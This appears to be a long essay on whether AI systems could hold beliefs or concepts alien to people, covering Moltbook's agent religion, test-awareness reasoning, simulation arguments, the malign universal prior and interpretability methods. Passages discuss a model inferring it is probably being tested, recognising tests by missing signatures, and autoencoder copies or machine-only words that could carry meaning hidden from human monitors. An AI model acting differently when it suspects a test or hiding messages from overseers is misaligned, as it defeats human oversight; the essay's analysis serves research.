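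According to the scripture, the agent once lived in "one brittle shell" (a single context window), and its identity scattered when the shell cracked. Then a being called the Claw taught it to molt, or shed what is stale and keep what is true. The religion has five tenets, three rituals and 32 verses, one of which is "Praise the bug report". *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the religion also has a lobster god named Lorb and promises that memory will survive through backups of SOUL.md.

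Almost every part of this has a human precedent. People already had creation stories, teachers from another realm, scriptures and hopes of surviving death. Only the application of these ideas to context windows and backups is new, and a reader needs just a short explanation of those terms to follow the rest. Hyde finds that many of the verses would suit people just as well as agents. Whether an agent's circumstances give it good reasons for unusual beliefs about memory and death is a separate question, and the answer does not depend on who came up with the lobster imagery.

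*MIT Technology Review* called Moltbook "AI theatre", but some well-known people took it very seriously. Elon Musk said it was "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which machines overtake people in intelligence. *Forbes* reported that people were directing the agents. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the platform claimed, and the news site 404 Media reported that anyone could have posted as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several widely shared screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

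### Telling people from agents by the clock

The security problems proved that people could have written the posts, but not which ones they wrote. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to identify those posts by their timing. An agent that OpenClaw wakes every four hours should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person may tell an agent to post at any time. Li therefore calculated each agent's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap.

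For example, gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours average 4 hours and have a coefficient of about 0.2. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours also average 4 hours, but their coefficient is about 1.4. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as influenced by people.

The data covered 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over two weeks. Only 9,838 agents had posted at least five times, as the method requires. Li classified 15.3 per cent of these as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as human-influenced, and the rest as somewhere in between. Li then looked for the first post about each of six subjects that had made headlines, including machine consciousness and hostility to people. None came from a clearly autonomous agent, and the account that first posted about Crustafarianism posted at irregular intervals. Li concluded that the religion was probably a human performance.

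The method has serious weaknesses. Li had no posts of known origin to test it on. An agent may also post irregularly without human help, because it decides each time it wakes whether to post. If it woke every four hours and posted at random half the time, its coefficient would be about 0.7 in the long run, which is too high for the method to classify it as autonomous.

Moltbook's shutdown after the security breach makes this problem worse. Li says it lasted 44 hours, but the stated start and end times are nearly 68 hours apart. If an agent posted exactly every four hours, with twenty such gaps and one of 68 hours during the shutdown, its coefficient would be about 1.9. That is well inside the human-influenced range, even though the agent kept to its schedule whenever the platform was up. Li describes removing only gaps shorter than one second, so the results may include many such agents.

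Li also used the shutdown as the main test of the method. The platform had reset every agent's login, and 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted in the first six hours after it reopened had irregular timing. Li takes this as a sign that people came back first and reconnected their agents by hand. But elsewhere Li writes that the regular agents resumed first because they needed no reconnecting. If so, the test counts against the method.

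Li also sees evidence that posts about Crustafarianism depended on human effort in their fall from 0.51 per cent of all posts before the shutdown to 0.18 per cent afterwards. Their share might also have fallen because the joke had grown old, or because advertising, as Li's figures show, made up more of the posts after the platform reopened.

Even perfect timing data would not show whose idea the religion was. An owner could write a lobster god into SOUL.md and leave the agent to preach on a regular schedule. Another owner could tell an agent at an odd hour to post something interesting, and the agent might make up a religion by itself. Li thinks the founding post's absurd humour and precise number of seats suggest a human author, but language models can easily write in that style too. The platform also suggested topics to agents, including the life of an AI agent.

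### Did the agents convert?

Other agents might have taken up Crustafarianism, whoever invented it. Zhang and colleagues thought religion had emerged "organically" on Moltbook. In data covering the first nine days, they counted 50 communities devoted to religion. They considered Crustafarianism the most notable, with 153 posts and 51 subscribers on a platform where 27,269 agents had been active. They compared the emergence of religion there to the sociologist Émile Durkheim's observation that groups create shared beliefs to give their members shared meaning.

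Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents on Moltbook shared beliefs or were reproducing patterns from their training. In their data, activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that many owners were directing their agents. The agents also rarely had back-and-forth exchanges. Almost nine in ten comments replied to a post instead of another comment, and only 4.1 per cent of the pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions. The researchers found religious talk by searching for keywords, which can show that a subject was common but not where it came from.

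Using data up to mid-March, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that one agent had written most of the posts about Crustafarianism, including one that urged others to spread the "Clawspel" to other platforms. Other agents contributed more than they did to any similar campaign on Moltbook, and some continued for a while after the main agent slowed down. But the church had become popular with people online, so some of these agents may have joined because their owners told them to.

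The church also offered agents a program that replaced their SOUL.md files with a version containing its gospel. An agent that ran it would have changed its religion without being persuaded. But fewer than ten of the posts sharing the installation instructions came from agents other than the main one.

In *Project Sid* (2024), researchers deliberately introduced a religion into a simulation by placing a few priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion invented by people, among a large number of other agents. The priests preached heavily, and the religion spread as they and their converts travelled to other towns. The agents clearly spread the religion, but people clearly chose it.

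It is less clear that the agents believed in Pastafarianism. The researchers counted an agent as a direct convert if it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it said "pasta" or "spaghetti". By this measure, an agent that denied the existence of the Spaghetti Monster would count as a direct convert, and one that mentioned spaghetti while planning dinner would count as an indirect convert. The researchers also did not allow for movement down the scale, so an agent that later rejected the religion would still count as a convert.

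### Whose belief would it be?

Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Let There Be Claws* that nobody can tell from Moltbook's public record how much of the religious talk came from people and how much from the agents. The owners' instructions and the SOUL.md files would help a great deal in answering this. If they showed that the owner of the agent that founded Crustafarianism had never mentioned religion or lobsters, the case that the agent invented it would be much stronger.

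But knowing where an agent's religion came from does not tell us whether the agent believes it. Most religious people learned their religion from others, and few people would say this makes their faith less real. An agent could likewise hold a belief that its owner wrote for it. It could also invent a religion in response to a prompt and never act on it again, as a novelist can invent one for a book.

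In the functional sense, an agent would believe in molting if attributing that belief to it helped predict what it did outside discussions of religion. For example, researchers could give Crustafarian agents and ordinary agents the same long programming job with limited storage, without mentioning the church, and count how often each group gave up space needed for the job to save its own memories. They should also remove the creed from the agents' files and see whether the difference remained. If it disappeared, the belief would have depended on the file. An agent that always runs with that file could still hold the belief, much as a forgetful person can rely on a notebook, but the underlying model would not hold it.

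No study has run this test on Moltbook's agents. Existing evidence shows that models can write fluently about religion and keep it up for a long time, but there is little sign that any of them holds a religion as a working belief. The agents' writing also shows no sign of an alien creed, since people could understand it once someone explained what a context window was.

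## Could an AI's situation give it good reasons for beliefs that people lack?

Crustafarian talk of lost memory borrowed its imagery from human religion, but the agents really do lose text that no longer fits in their context windows. Other facts about AI systems are even stranger by human standards. A system can read about its makers, who can copy it, pause it for a month, restart it from a saved file, or put it through an invented emergency to see what it does. A system that reasoned carefully from these facts might conclude that unseen makers had arranged its surroundings to judge its conduct. A model that concluded this during a test would be right, even though the same claim from a person would sound like a religious belief or a symptom of illness.

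### One real case in a thousand

Suppose a model that handles a company's accounts finds messages suggesting that a manager is stealing. Testers staged 999 of every 1,000 situations like this one, the other is real, and the model has this information. How confident should it be that this situation is staged?

The obvious answer is 99.9 per cent, but the figure of 999 in 1,000 is a fact about the world, and the model can know it without knowing which of the thousand situations it is in. Philosophers call beliefs about who, where or when one is "self-locating". For example, if an operator copies a running model onto four computers, each copy may know everything about all four machines and still not know which one it is on.

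To get from the proportion to the probability, the model must assume that if it has no information about which of the situations is its own, it should treat them all as equally likely. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, defends a rule of this kind, which he calls a bland indifference principle. He gives the example of a stretch of DNA that has no visible effect. If x% of people carry it, someone who has not had a DNA test should be x% confident of carrying it. He also supports the rule with an argument about betting. Applied here, a model that bet on "staged" in all thousand situations would win 999 times.

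The rule applies only while nothing in the input favours either answer. Real correspondence contains tedious details that testers seldom think to invent. If a long quarrel about parking spaces appeared in half of real cases and 1 per cent of staged ones, then a thousand situations would contain on average about ten staged quarrels and half a real one. A model that noticed such a quarrel should lower its confidence that it is being tested to about 95 per cent.

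The model also has to decide whether to count conversations or messages. Suppose each staged conversation lasts ten messages and the real one lasts ten thousand. If the model can see that it is on the fifth message, it should still be 99.9 per cent confident that the conversation is staged. But if the earlier messages have dropped out of its context window and it cannot tell how far the conversation has gone, it might count messages instead. There are 9,990 staged messages and 10,000 real ones, so its confidence should then be about 50 per cent.

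A model that is nearly sure it is being tested still has good reason to be careful. Suppose it is 99.9% sure, a wrong payment would cost a real company £1 million, and needless caution in a test would waste £10 of the testers' time. Carelessness then has an expected cost of about £1,000 and caution costs about £10, so the model should check the payment.

### The accountant at her desk

In the one real case, an accountant at the company is writing to the model. She accepts that 999 in 1,000 such cases are tests, but she is certain that hers is real because she is sitting in the office and has met the manager. The model has the same figure but not her evidence, so it reasonably but wrongly concludes that she is almost certainly a tester's invention.

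A real accountant who asks an AI model for help has evidence that she is not part of a test, but she can't pass that evidence on, and telling the model will not help much. She can write "This is not a test", but testers can write that too. If the accountants that testers invent say it as often as real ones do, her message should not change the model's confidence that it is being tested.

Yet a person who drew one of the thousand transcripts at random, knowing nothing else about it, should agree with the model. So people can follow the model's reasoning and can even put themselves in a position where it applies to them. Developers could also remove the disagreement by attaching a digital signature to every real task and never to a test. But the model would then recognise tests by the missing signature, so its behaviour in them would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves on real tasks.

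### Bostrom's simulation argument

Bostrom used similar reasoning about people. He assumed that a computer running a detailed enough simulation of a human brain would be conscious, and asked what a far more advanced, "posthuman" civilisation could compute. He estimated that an "ancestor-simulation", his term for a simulation of humankind's entire mental history, would take between 10^33 and 10^36 operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations per second, so it could finish within about a millionth of a second.

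The fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is then

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

Here f_P is the fraction of civilisations at the human level that survive to become posthuman, f_I is the fraction of those interested in running ancestor-simulations, and N_I is the average number that an interested civilisation runs. The 1 stands for each civilisation's original history. Suppose one civilisation in a hundred survives, one survivor in a hundred is interested, and each interested one runs a million simulations. Multiplying the three gives 100 simulated histories for every original one. f_sim is then 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

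Since N_I could be far larger than a million, f_sim will be close to 1 unless f_P or f_I is tiny. Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations become posthuman, almost none of those that do run ancestor-simulations, or almost everybody with experiences like ours is simulated. Only the third, combined with the indifference principle, implies that a person should be nearly certain of being simulated. Bostrom thought it sensible to divide his confidence roughly evenly among the three.

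The indifference principle is the most disputed part of Bostrom's simulation argument. Weatherson's *Are You a Sim?* distinguishes five readings of the principle and argues that none supports Bostrom's conclusion, because two are false, two do not lead to that conclusion, and the fifth needs a further assumption that we have no reason to make.

Another objection is that the simulation argument undermines its own evidence. People believe that enormous computers are possible because of what they have observed about physics, but if they are simulated, physics in the simulators' world may be different. One possible reply is that the argument still works if we suppose that our evidence is accurate. *Paper on the simulation argument*, an online discussion of this objection, includes the response that accurate evidence would make it much less likely that we are simulated, so we could no longer treat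 ourselves as a typical case.

In *Simulation expectation*, Thomas (2021) offers a new argument that people are probably simulated, and considers how far the argument depends on an "internalist" view of evidence. On that view, two people to whom everything seems the same have the same evidence, even if one of them is simulated. Someone who rejects this view could say that the model with a real accountant has better evidence than a model with an invented one, although the two inputs match word for word. That may be right as a theory of evidence, but it doesn't help the model, which would have to determine whether its accountant was real before it could use the difference.

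These objections are weaker against the model's belief that it is being tested. Nobody has ever observed an ancestor-simulation, whereas developers run tests on models and publish reports about them. If the model is in a test, then tests exist, so the belief does not undermine its own evidence, though the model could still be mistaken about how common they are. Thomas also rejects the common idea that people who found or ran many simulations would have to become more confident that they were simulated themselves. One reason to doubt this idea is that those people would be looking at the simulations from outside, whereas a model that reads about tests of models like itself may be inside one of them.

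### Are the makers gods?

Bostrom drew what he called "loose analogies" between his argument and religion. The simulators would have created the world that simulated people see. They would be more intelligent than those people, could break the world's physical laws, and could watch everything that happened in it. They could also provide an afterlife by running someone again after death. Unlike the God of most monotheists, however, the simulators might be simulated themselves and have their own makers to fear. Bostrom suggested that if nobody could be sure of being unsimulated, everybody might have a selfish reason to behave well. His website, *The Simulation Argument*, quotes the philosopher David Pearce calling the argument "perhaps the first interesting argument for the existence of a Creator in 2000 years", and describes this as an exaggerated compliment.

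Some religious thinkers take the likeness more seriously. In *God, the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation*, Cannon (2024) argues that it is incoherent to trust in a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. He considers it reasonable to believe in whatever functions as God, whether or not anyone calls it supernatural.

The developers of a language model meet only some of Bostrom's conditions. They made the model, and they can rewind, edit and delete it. But Bostrom's simulators could track what every simulated person believed, and interpretability researchers are a long way from doing that with a model. Developers are also not more intelligent than their models at everything. More importantly, power over a creature does not make its maker worthy of worship, as Professor Dobb recognises in Lem's "Non Serviam". A model could believe that it has makers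 who watch it and decide whether it will run again, and people would agree. They would disagree only if it added that its makers deserved to be obeyed in everything, which is a moral claim that the facts about how the model is stored and run do not support.

### Norms from the rest of the universe

A superintelligent system might consider the preferences of beings other than its developers. Bostrom (2024) argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that there is probably a "cosmic host", a being or group of beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. The host might include simulators, distant civilisations, superintelligent machines or gods. The universe may be infinite, in which case it almost certainly contains very advanced civilisations. The simulation argument and some theories of physics suggest other ways a host could exist.

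The members of this host might have developed norms, as countries have. Most of them would be too far apart to meet, but they could still predict one another's choices. For example, a civilisation might help only those it expects would have helped if their positions were reversed, which would give all of them a reason to be helpful. Bostrom thinks people and their machines could have prudential reasons to respect such norms, because the host might affect what happens to them, and moral reasons too. He compares the moral case to sharing a train's sleeping compartment with passengers who all want the window open. Somebody strong enough to shut it may still have a duty to leave it open. He therefore proposes that people build any superintelligence to be a good cosmic citizen.

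*What can we say about the cosmic host?*, a 2026 critique, sets out five assumptions behind the argument. Advanced civilisations must be rational in some recognisable sense, some must be able to coordinate, they must have stable preferences about the universe at large, those preferences must give us reasons, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption were 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be about a third.

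The existence of a host is the easiest premise to grant, partly because Bostrom defines it so broadly. It is harder to grant that its members agree. A larger universe contains more civilisations, but also more kinds of them, and Bostrom allows that they might work at cross-purposes. The critique lists several kinds that would issue no norms. They might hide for fear of attack, switch themselves off for billions of years until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy, or stay silent because they think contact would make younger civilisations too alike. The critique also points out that a rule is domination, not a norm, if it holds only because a stronger party can impose it.

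The premise about discovery is probably the weakest. Nobody has heard from a host, so even a superintelligence would have to infer its wishes by guessing how such beings think. One can imagine a host that rewards boldness as easily as one that rewards humility. Bostrom's best answer is that hosts with very different values would all prefer a cooperative newcomer to a quarrelsome one. That is plausible, but people already have ordinary reasons to want cooperative machines. His more specific suggestions are much weaker. For example, he tentatively suggests that the host would dislike delays that raise the chance that nobody ever builds a superintelligence.

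Each of these premises is as true or false for a machine as it is for a person, although a superintelligence might be better at judging them. Current models show little sign of being drawn to the conclusion. In early tests that the critique describes, they stayed anchored to human interests, and written principles that pointed elsewhere did not easily change this.

### A predictor that suspects it is being simulated

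In 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a stranger way of reaching a similar belief. It concerns an ideal predictor, a mathematical object that nobody could build.

A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner starts with before seeing any evidence. The universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, assigns a probability to every sequence of ones and zeros. It gives each computer program a weight of 2^−L, where L is the program's length in bits, so a program that is ten bits shorter than another gets about a thousand times the weight. The probability of a sequence is the total weight of the programs that print it. To predict the next bit, the predictor discards every program that got an earlier bit wrong, then compares the total weight of the remaining programs that print a one next with the total weight of those that print a zero. A program's running time does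 not affect its weight.

Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out Christiano's argument in detail. In outline:

1. The predictor receives data from a camera and uses its predictions to make important decisions.
2. One program that fits the data simulates our universe and then picks out this camera. The laws of physics may be short, but saying which spot in the universe to read from takes many bits.
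3. Other short programs simulate other universes. Some of these will produce intelligent life if they run for long enough, and running time costs nothing.
4. The inhabitants might work out that predictors like this one exist and want to influence their decisions. They could simulate the predictor's surroundings and write the camera's data somewhere easy to find in their own universe.
5. A program that simulates their universe and reads from that spot would then fit the data too. It could be shorter than the ordinary program, because the inhabitants have done the work of finding an important camera.
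6. Once their program had most of the weight, the inhabitants could change the data at a crucial moment and so change the decision.

Suppose the ordinary program takes 1,400 bits and the inhabitants' program takes 1,380. The predictor would then consider simulators about a million times more likely than the ordinary program to be producing its observations. Xu guesses that between 10 and 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify a universe with such inhabitants.

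In a review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy describes a being of godlike intelligence whom wizards summon to save their world. It soon understands the world's laws, but they don't explain why it is the summoned being rather than a milkmaid. The existence of simulators would explain this, because anyone who wanted to influence the world would simulate its most powerful mind. The being decides that the simulators are its true summoners and sets out to serve them. A milkmaid who knew the same physics would have much less reason to believe in simulators, because few people would bother to deceive her.

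### Why the argument may fail

The universal prior is uncomputable, meaning no program can calculate it exactly. nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?*, objects that beings inside a program therefore cannot simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate someone using an approximation, but practical approximations favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe full of simulators is extremely slow. A commenter replied that influence does not require a full simulation. For example, an expert advising a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust without simulating the government.

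John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, pointed to a mathematical guarantee that, given enough data, the ideal predictor does as well as the best program in any world a computer could generate. Simulators who want to keep their influence must therefore keep predicting correctly, and a program that gets one bit wrong is permanently excluded. Wentworth added that the guarantee fails if the world depends on the predictor's own outputs, as it would if people acted on them. Christiano replied that simulators could save their one false prediction for a decision on which no feedback would arrive in time, but he agreed that the problem is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases.

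Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, attributes the problem to the ideal predictor not expecting to be part of the world it predicts or to be running on a computer. It therefore finds it surprising that its data come from a robot's camera rather than from the inside of a star. Simulators who care about decision-makers would explain this. Wyeth compares this reasoning to arguing "I think, therefore God exists". He now takes the argument more seriously than he once did, but he lists many conditions that the simulators' universe would have to meet and guesses that the prior is probably harmless in practice. A real AI system can know that it runs on a computer and that people attach cameras to computers, so it has less reason to be surprised.

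That does not refute the general idea. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that it depends little on the universal prior. Any reasoner might suspect that it was in a simulation if it thought that powerful beings had a strong motive to simulate someone in exactly its position. The model with the accounts has a modest version of this suspicion and good evidence for the beings and their motive, while the ideal predictor has only a long chain of speculation. In the discussion of Xu's post, Kosoy pointed out that people already do counterintuitive things because they believe gods would send them to heaven or hell. A commenter replied that it was hard to imagine being more than 95 per cent confident of any argument about simulators, because there would always be a doubt about whether this was a sensible way to think.

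### The same rules from a different place

People can understand all these beliefs without accepting them, which is the mildest kind of gap. This example is unusual, though, because the accountant need not think the model has made a mistake. Evans-Pritchard thought the Azande reasoned logically from false premises, whereas the model in the one real case reasons logically from true premises and reaches a false conclusion, just as anyone who keeps making a bet that loses one time in a thousand will eventually lose. The accountant and the model share their concepts and rules of evidence, so they hardly have different frameworks at all.

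A difference over priors is more fundamental, because a reasoner uses its prior to weigh all its evidence. This makes the prior a basic assumption in Wittgenstein's sense. Two reasoners with different priors can see the same camera footage and disagree about whether simulators produced it, and neither can use the footage to show that the other's prior is wrong. Even so, anyone who knows what a computer program is can understand the universal prior in an afternoon.

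## Can people find and learn concepts that only a machine has?

The universal prior is easy to learn because its definition uses only ideas that people already have. An alien concept would have no such definition. To learn one, people would first have to find it inside the machine, then either describe it or learn to use it without a description.

### Finding a concept before understanding it

People can locate a representation in a network without being able to interpret it, which means saying what it represents. With familiar concepts they can usually do both, since people who search a network for refusal know what they are looking for. With an unfamiliar concept, they may be like a mechanic who finds the wire that stops an unfamiliar machine without knowing what signal the wire carries.

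Pierucci and colleagues therefore propose searching in the opposite order from the usual one:

1. Find a structure, such as a direction in the activations, that turns up reliably across many prompts and data sets.
2. Strengthen or suppress it and measure what happens to the model's behaviour.
3. Make equally large changes in random directions, to see whether any disturbance would have had the same effect.
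4. Repeat the test on fresh data, having fixed the measurement in advance.
5. Only then look for a description of what the structure represents.

Suppose that strengthening a direction raises the share of tasks in which a model searches the web from 20 to 45 per cent, while random changes of the same size never raise it above 22 per cent. The direction evidently has a specific effect. Ten people then study the inputs that activate it most, and each writes a description. If none of the descriptions predicts which new inputs will activate the direction, but its effect on web searches stays the same, the direction is a candidate for an alien concept.

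The fresh data matter because if a team screens 1,000 useless directions, about ten will pass a significance test at the 1% level by chance. Suppressing a structure also takes care, because setting an activation to zero doesn't necessarily remove what it represents, just as zero degrees doesn't mean there is no temperature.

The last step is the weak point, because people who fail to find a description now may find one later. A later description can rule out a candidate at any time, so no test can permanently confirm that a concept is alien. An odd effect doesn't make a concept alien either. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a direction that makes the first and fifteenth words of an answer more likely to contain the letter "a", which would be peculiar but which anybody could understand.

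Their proposal, published in September 2026, outlines a research programme with hypothetical examples. In one, researchers would gradually push a model's activations from "love" towards Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and look for a stable state in between that affects what the model writes. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have found a clear case of an alien concept in a language model.

Sparse autoencoders are an obvious source of candidate concepts because they don't need human labels. But a feature can look meaningful and have little effect on what the network computes. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments, published by Menon and colleagues in 2025, on formal languages, whose rules are completely known. Some features closely tracked recognisable properties of the text, but changing them had only a limited effect on the network's computation. The results also depended heavily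 on how the researchers had set up the autoencoder.

Similarly, a thermometer on a boiler tracks the water's temperature, but warming the thermometer with a match won't heat the water. A feature with a clear human label may likewise track something without affecting what the model does. A feature that nobody can label may do the same, or may just be a by-product of the autoencoder, so researchers need to test its effect on the model before trying to interpret it.

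### Describing activations in sentences

Searching for a description by hand is slow. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained models to do it instead.

A natural language autoencoder uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a short text about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The researchers measure success as

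fraction of variance explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

A pair scores 0 if it does no better than guessing the average, and 1 if it is perfect. Theirs scored between 0.6 and 0.8. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports 0.7 for an autoencoder that its authors trained on the open-weight model Qwen.

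In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model began the second, the verbaliser's text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the text to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. This worked about half the time, and the model then most often ended its couplet with "mouse" or "house". So the text had captured something the model was using.

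Researchers have also used the method to find out why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The verbaliser's texts suggested that the model was persistently treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which only the questions had been translated into English.

But verbalisers also generate false details. One text about the couplet mentioned a line about a white jacket, but the input contained no such line. According to Anthropic's research summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's researchers read the texts for recurring themes and try to confirm what they find by other methods.

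A concept with no equivalent in words could end up, along with any noise, in the 20 to 40 per cent of the variance that the texts fail to explain. The verbaliser might also describe the concept in the nearest human words, and its text would then be right in its general theme but wrong in its details. The verbaliser's ordinary inventions follow the same pattern, so a reader could not tell an alien concept from a mistake.

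The two copies could even develop a private code. The reconstruction score doesn't depend on what the text means to people, so "carrot" could stand for anything the reconstructor had learned to associate with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far, which keeps the text readable. But readable text can still contain a code. One way to check is to reword a text without changing its meaning. If the reconstruction becomes much worse, the exact wording carried information that a human reader would miss.

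### The words a model is ready to say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the model's vocabulary, which consists of words and pieces of words. For each item, they calculate how much a small change in an activation would affect the model's tendency to produce that item, either immediately or later on. They average this over 1,000 texts, because they want to know what the activation generally disposes the model to say, whatever the sentence. The result for a given layer is a grid of numbers,

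J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activation at that layer, and h_final is the state from which the model produces its next word. The symbol ∂ means a very small change, so the fraction measures how much the final state changes for each small change in h. Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's last step gives a score for every item in the vocabulary. Mathematicians call this kind of grid a Jacobian, so the researchers call their method the Jacobian lens.

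The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens. When they replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model named rugby as the sport it had been thinking of.

The researchers use "J-space" to mean everything that a few of these word directions, typically no more than 25, can represent together. It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, but some tasks depend on it. When they suppressed it heavily, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentences and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy fell almost to zero on questions that required it to combine several facts silently.

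The lens has no separate direction for a concept that lacks a single-word name. Even "prompt injection", the name for an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read, shows up as two separate items. An alien concept might show up as several unrelated words, or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes get words they can't make sense of, and they don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a single-word name, or something they have failed to recognise.

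At least 90 per cent of the variance lies outside the J-space, but the features there mostly deal with grammar and bookkeeping, so this doesn't mean that most of a model's thinking is alien. Familiar concepts also lie mostly outside the J-space. When the researchers split each of the model's representations of ordinary concepts in two, the part inside the J-space typically held only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance. Yet the model's reports of a concept depended mostly on that small part. Swapping one concept for another within the J-space brought the new one into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when the researchers swapped the larger part.

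The suppression results are some evidence that language models rely on named concepts when they reason silently in several steps. The results don't rule out that the models also use wordless concepts, because a lens built to find words could not reveal them. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that words may be so important because they are all the model can produce. They predict that a model able to generate images could develop a visual counterpart.

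### "Give me a lack answer"

People who cannot describe a concept can still give it a name. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, study a way of teaching a model a new word for a concept. It works on the word's embedding, the list of numbers that the model looks up when it reads the word:

1. Freeze the model, so that training cannot change anything it has already learned.
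2. Add a new word to its vocabulary, starting with the embedding of an unrelated word such as "accurate".
3. Collect questions with answers that show the concept, along with the answers the model would normally give.
4. After each question, add the request "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap.
5. Adjust only the new word's embedding, so that the answers showing the concept become more likely and gain on the normal ones.

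The researchers tried this with seven simple concepts, including flattery, refusal and wrong answers, on Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight Google model. Each new word had 2,100 training examples. On average, the words moved the model's behaviour 92 per cent of the way from its normal answers to the examples. The word for long answers moved it only 36 per cent of the way.

Because the rest of the model is unchanged, people can ask it in English what the new word means. Gemma learned one word from wrong answers, and described the answers that word called for as incomplete and "like a digital shrug". Such a description might be a guess, so the researchers tested each one by substituting it for the word and checking whether the model behaved the same way. On average, longer descriptions moved the model's behaviour 83 per cent of the way towards the word's effect, while the model's first synonym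 moved it only 25 per cent.

One of the new words stood for single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms, its list included "lack". This looked like a mistake, but they tested it by adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions. Gemma's replies fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its lack answer on how to make tiramisu, for example, was "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same request cut the median reply from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model that had never been given the new word, from 37 sentences to 4.

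Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because the models use it to mean brevity, although no person would read it that way. Brevity is a familiar concept, and anyone can quickly learn this use of the word. But the example shows that a common English word can affect a model in a way that human readers wouldn't expect. People who monitor messages between AI agents could understand every word and still misjudge what a message will do. Gemma and Gemini both use "lack" this way, possibly because they come from the same company, and models from other developers might not.

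People had chosen all seven of these concepts. A later experiment came closer to a distinction that belongs to a machine. The researchers trained a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability. Anyone can understand that criterion, but a person shown two answers often couldn't tell which one met it. The new word gave some control over this property, whereas putting examples in the prompt generally failed. People can therefore use a word to ask for something they couldn't pick out themselves. Much like someone who defines "gloobish" by a machine's red light, they would need training of their own to learn the concept.

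### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached a superhuman standard by playing only against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that people lack and tried to teach those concepts to four of the world's strongest players. A version of the study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

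AlphaZero uses a neural network to judge positions and suggest moves, and a search procedure to explore what might follow. The researchers took positions in which two late versions of the program, one of them clearly stronger, preferred different moves. This favoured ideas that AlphaZero had learned towards the end of its training. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered, and looked for a list of numbers v such that, at every step,

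v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ is the network's activation in the chosen line and z⁻ is its activation in a rejected one. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, which gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. With two numbers instead of thousands, v = (1, 0) would score a chosen position with activation (3, 5) at 3 and a rejected one with activation (2, 9) at 2. If a plan worked by preventing something, the researchers reversed the inequality. Many choices of v would satisfy these conditions, so they took the one whose numbers had the smallest total, ignoring signs. This sets most of the numbers to zero and leaves out irrelevant detail.

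The method produced many candidate concepts, but many of these were familiar ideas or quirks of a single position. To find out which could be taught, the researchers collected positions that strongly showed each concept. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to copy the full program's moves in some of these positions, tested it on the rest, and compared it with a version trained on random positions. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

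The researchers then tested whether the concepts were new. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from games between strong human players through the network. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. The researchers kept a concept only if they could rebuild it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from an equal number of patterns in the human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Out of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

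The novelty filter compares games rather than what players know, so it could pass an idea that grandmasters fully understand but rarely use because they seldom get the chance or think it too risky.

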